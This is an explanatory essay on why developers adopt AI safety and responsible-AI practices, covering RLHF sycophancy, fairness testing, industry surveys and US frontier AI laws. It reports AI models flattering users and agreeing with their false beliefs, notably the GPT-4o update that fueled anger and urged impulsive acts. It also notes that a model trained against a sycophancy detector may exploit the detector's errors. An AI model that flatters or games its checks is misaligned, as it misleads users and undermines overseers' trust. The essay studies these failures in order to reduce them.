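The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost 16.7 points in mathematics and gained 4.7 in truthfulness. A team building a mathematics tutor on Qwen would probably reject that trade-off.

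Researchers disagree about whether every safety method makes a model less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the loss inevitable and cites an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more ability the safer it became. But *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports safety gains with virtually no loss of ability, and its model scored 4.09% higher in mathematics than the version without safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from several kinds of evidence that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The table supports this, since the same procedure had very different effects on the two models.

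According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to use a safety technique if its tax is low, where the tax includes both lost ability and the difficulty of implementing the technique. In the inequality, lost ability makes b negative and a difficult implementation raises c. The paper's own method adds synthetic text to the data a company already trains on and needs no new algorithm. The claim about developers is a plausible prediction, not a measurement of what they adopt.

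### When people reward flattery

Because RLHF trains a model to please people, it can also teach the model to agree with their mistakes. This tendency is called sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. In a simplified case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores d points more than every answer that corrects it. Training at strength β then changes the odds of agreement:

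new odds = old odds × e^(β × d)

Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If agreement scores one point higher than correction, training at strength 1 raises the odds to 0.68, or 40% agreement, and strength 2 raises them to 1.85, or 65%. If correction scores one point higher, training at strength 1 lowers agreement to about 8%. The same method can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the raters preferred. Training has little effect where the original model almost always gives the correction. A model that agrees once in 1,000 times would still agree less than three times in 1,000 after training at strength 1.

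Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and correction more common on the rest. The researchers had told the model which side to take, so the share could differ for answers it would write without that instruction.

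They also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that share their misconceptions. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products collect this kind of rating.

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the GPT-4o update that became notorious for flattery, which weakened the influence of its other reward signals. It released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much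 on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company had told testers to look at tone and style, without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but it did well in A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions, and OpenAI released it. Product teams willingly use A/B tests to evaluate quality, and here the tests favored the less safe model. Users soon complained because the flattery was so obvious. Milder flattery might have earned the same good ratings without any complaints.

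Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible, but they did not measure how well this works in practice. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, such as a probe, and a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

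### Benefits that go to someone else

Fairness testing offers the engineer much less than RLHF. One common measure, equal opportunity, is met when a model accepts the same share of qualified people in each group. Suppose a bank's model approves 180 of 200 qualified men (90%) and 70 of 100 qualified women (70%). At the men's rate, 20 more women would have received loans. The bank loses some good customers and risks a lawsuit. The engineer who ran the test now has to find the cause and may have to delay the launch. An ordinary bug also makes work, but the engineer would usually have had to deal with it eventually. Without the fairness test, the women might never have learned why the bank refused them.

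Many free tools exist for these tests, but most are no longer maintained. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found 62 open-source fairness projects, of which only 20 were still active. People abandon open-source projects of every kind, so the figure doesn't show that fairness tools are abandoned more often than others.

Documentation mostly helps people who come later. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly. The engineer who writes one already knows this. The reader may be a colleague who wants to use the model for a different purpose two years later, or a customer deciding whether to trust it. The author benefits mainly by answering fewer questions, but has to update the card whenever the model changes.

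Engineers benefit least from safety evaluations for rare, severe harms. Suppose a test of whether a model could help someone attack a water supply takes 80 hours to build and gives the engineer no immediate benefit. It lowers the yearly chance of such an attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, and an attack would do damage equivalent to 10 million hours of work. On average, the test prevents damage equivalent to 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 hours of work a year, which is 125 times the hours spent building it.

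Almost none of that saving goes to the people who decide. An engineer who would bear a millionth of the loss saves 36 seconds. A company that would bear a thousandth saves 10 hours, far less than the 80 hours of work. A ready-made test from the public collection for Inspect, the free evaluation framework, might reduce the work to 8 hours. The company would then save slightly more time than it used, but an engineer deciding alone would not. Nobody knows the real chance of such an attack or the damage it would do, but even if the damage were ten times as large, the engineer would save only 6 minutes.

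### What 161 studies found

Employers and governments have done much to spread these practices. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", a common name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025, and all involved people who work in industry.

Early studies often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job. Later studies found much more awareness, a lot of it shaped by regulation and company policy. People in the United States and Britain often first took notice when their employer announced a policy, while Europeans cited EU law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Four surveys asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and privacy, which had the best-established law behind it,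 came first in all four.

Toolkits and formal roles have also spread. Before 2022, few practitioners knew of fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360. Studies since 2023 have found teams using them to audit products and praising them for saving the work of building everything from scratch. Some companies now employ engineers, designers and policy analysts specifically to work on responsible AI. Fairness testing used to depend on individual enthusiasts and chance discoveries, but at some companies it is now routine.

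Documentation changed in a similar way. Early studies found that teams often had none, or kept piecemeal notes for their own use. More recently, some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance targets. This gives employees a personal reason to write for strangers and has kept them documenting despite the effort, though some practitioners worry that the documents will become mere paperwork.

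A formal requirement didn't always have this effect. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, Deng and colleagues found that organizations required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right skills, and the testing remained improvised. On Maven Central, by contrast, a package-signing requirement led to far more valid signatures. One likely reason is that a computer can check whether a signature is present, whereas judging a fairness test takes expertise.

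That expertise is scarce. More than 120 of the studies found that even people responsible for this work lacked knowledge or training. Some people tried to remove bias by deleting the column that records a person's sex, which can fail because other information, such as job history, may reveal it. Others ran all the measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to cite as proof that the model was fair. More than 120 studies also reported that companies prioritized responsible AI below other development work.

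Practitioners described four ways to win more support from their managers: reducing the effort the work takes, citing long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customers who ask for the work, and pointing to the law. Reducing the effort lowers c in the inequality. Anticipated laws also help, because companies often write policies and hire staff before enforcement begins. Arguments from profit may produce only shallow changes, and some companies have adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

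Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, while 106 relied on interviews. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners believe influences them, but much weaker evidence of what actually influences them. Most of the studies also had different participants, so part of the apparent progress may come from interviewing specialists whose jobs didn't exist in 2019. Most were about older kinds of machine learning, with little on generative AI or the companies that train frontier models.

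### What product managers do

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) adds to the limited research on generative AI. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers, who decide what a team builds and when it ships, and surveyed 303 people who work in product management. About 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one responsible practice.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
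|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about a model's limitations | 38.3% |
| Documentation and other transparency measures | 30.7% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% |
| Red teaming or similar tests | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

Respondents could easily count toward the 80%. The survey included people who only used chatbots at work, and they could qualify by keeping private data out of a prompt. Only 49% gave their role as product manager, and all the answers are self-reported. The order of the practices is more informative. An individual can protect data or ask a question without permission, but an audit or red teaming takes staff, money and time before launch.

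Leadership commitment, company principles and company policies were each associated with every practice. The largest odds ratio, 14.44, linked having a policy on generative AI to red teaming. The paper says this makes red teaming up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates the link. If 5% of people without such a policy did red teaming, that odds ratio would mean about 43% of those with one did, or eight to nine times the share. The link is still strong, though a company that already does red teaming may be more likely to write a policy about it.

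Clear incentives were associated with audits, bias tests and red teaming, but not significantly with protecting privacy or with transparency measures. This fits the inequality, because people need less reward to do something easy. The usual incentives favor speed. One manager said "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another manager trusted that colleagues in other departments had already approved a tool. Engineers and ethicists tend to see product managers as the decision-makers, so at some companies each group may think the decision belongs to another.

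### Stories for the unconvinced

When engineers gain little from a practice themselves, a company can try to make them care about the people who benefit. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, first observed a company whose governance team offered templates, training and coaching, which data scientists mostly ignored. One data scientist said the project had no responsible AI concerns, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to satisfy clients.

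The researchers then built a system in which a language model invents stories about harm caused by the engineer's own product. In one story, software that schedules elevator repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible elevator and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the elevator traps a disabled employee who depends on it. The system looks for harms and victims that an engineer might not expect, then picks the most severe stories.

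Twenty-nine practitioners, most not already committed to responsible AI, looked for possible harms in their own projects. They did one task without stories and a second with either two of these memorable stories or two plain ones of similar length.

| Group | Time without stories | Time with stories | New kinds of harm found with stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
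| Memorable stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

Both groups first did the task without stories, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second task. But this applies equally to both groups, and the difference between them is large. People who read the memorable stories may have taken extra time because they were confused, but they also found more kinds of harm. One participant who had dismissed the subject conceded that a code-writing model could work worse for programmers who don't write in English.

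The stories may work for the same reason as Rogers's cue-to-action. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no increase in signing after attacks on other companies, but these stories describe a failure of the engineer's own system. The stories give the engineer no practical benefit, but they may strengthen the engineer's conscience, which the inequality leaves out.

It isn't clear how long the effect lasts. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read memorable stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data, but people who had changed nothing may have been less likely to reply. Choosing stories for their severity could also draw attention away from more likely harms and toward dramatic ones. In an evaluation of the stories, 89% of the memorable ones were rated relevant, compared with 98% of the plain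 ones.

### Frontier laws and evaluators inside the companies

Three American states now have laws governing safety at the companies that train the most capable models, rather than relying on conscience or company policy. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes all three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the audits in Illinois.

| State and law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
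|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

These laws make some voluntary practices mandatory. But each company still writes its own safety framework, so it has a good deal of control over which evaluations it promises to run. The penalties are also small relative to revenue. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so these companies may worry more about bad publicity than the fine.

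A published framework also doesn't show outsiders whether the company follows it. Illinois won't send in auditors until 2028, but two companies have already let evaluators in by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research group Transluce. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

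An evaluator with this access may see failures and internal disagreements that never appear in a published report. Unlike a product team, which has to release the model, the evaluator is also there to find problems. But Deng and colleagues warn that evaluators whom a company funds or commissions are not truly independent, because the company chooses the assessment and controls its terms. Anthropic's lack of a veto partly answers this objection. A legally required audit answers it more fully, because the company can't opt out.

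### Preparation or false comfort

Practices that engineers adopt for their own benefit could make later requirements easier to meet. An auditor in 2028 will want to know what a company tested and what it found, and a team that already evaluates every change will have records to show. Some outside evaluators also use tools that ordinary engineering helped develop. Apollo Research runs its tests in Inspect, and Goodfire has worked on interpretability for commercial customers. RLHF gave alignment researchers practical experience and real failures to study, including sycophancy. Some proposals more ambitious than RLHF build on its techniques.

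The opposite worry is that a team will adopt only the profitable safety practices and consider itself safe. RLHF can make a model's answers look good without making them true, so a developer might see fewer signs that something is wrong. Defenders of RLHF reply that researchers can still train models without it, and that developers would otherwise have hidden the same symptoms with cruder fixes. Organizations can also mistake procedures for results. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that American employers set up human resources procedures in response to discrimination law, and that courts treated these procedures as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. The review suggests that something similar may be starting in responsible AI.

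There is little direct evidence that easy safety practices displace harder ones, or that useful tools lead engineers to do safety work. In Smith and colleagues' survey, three times as many people protected private data as did red teaming, but those who did only the easier work might otherwise have done nothing. A Microsoft team moved its red teaming into its quality evaluation software, but it already had to do red teaming before a release, so this example doesn't show that the software led to the work.

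State laws now place a similar obligation on frontier developers, but not on most engineers who build on their models. An online shop, for example, can test whether its assistant quotes the right refund policy, see complaints fall, and never check whether the assistant treats some customers worse than others.
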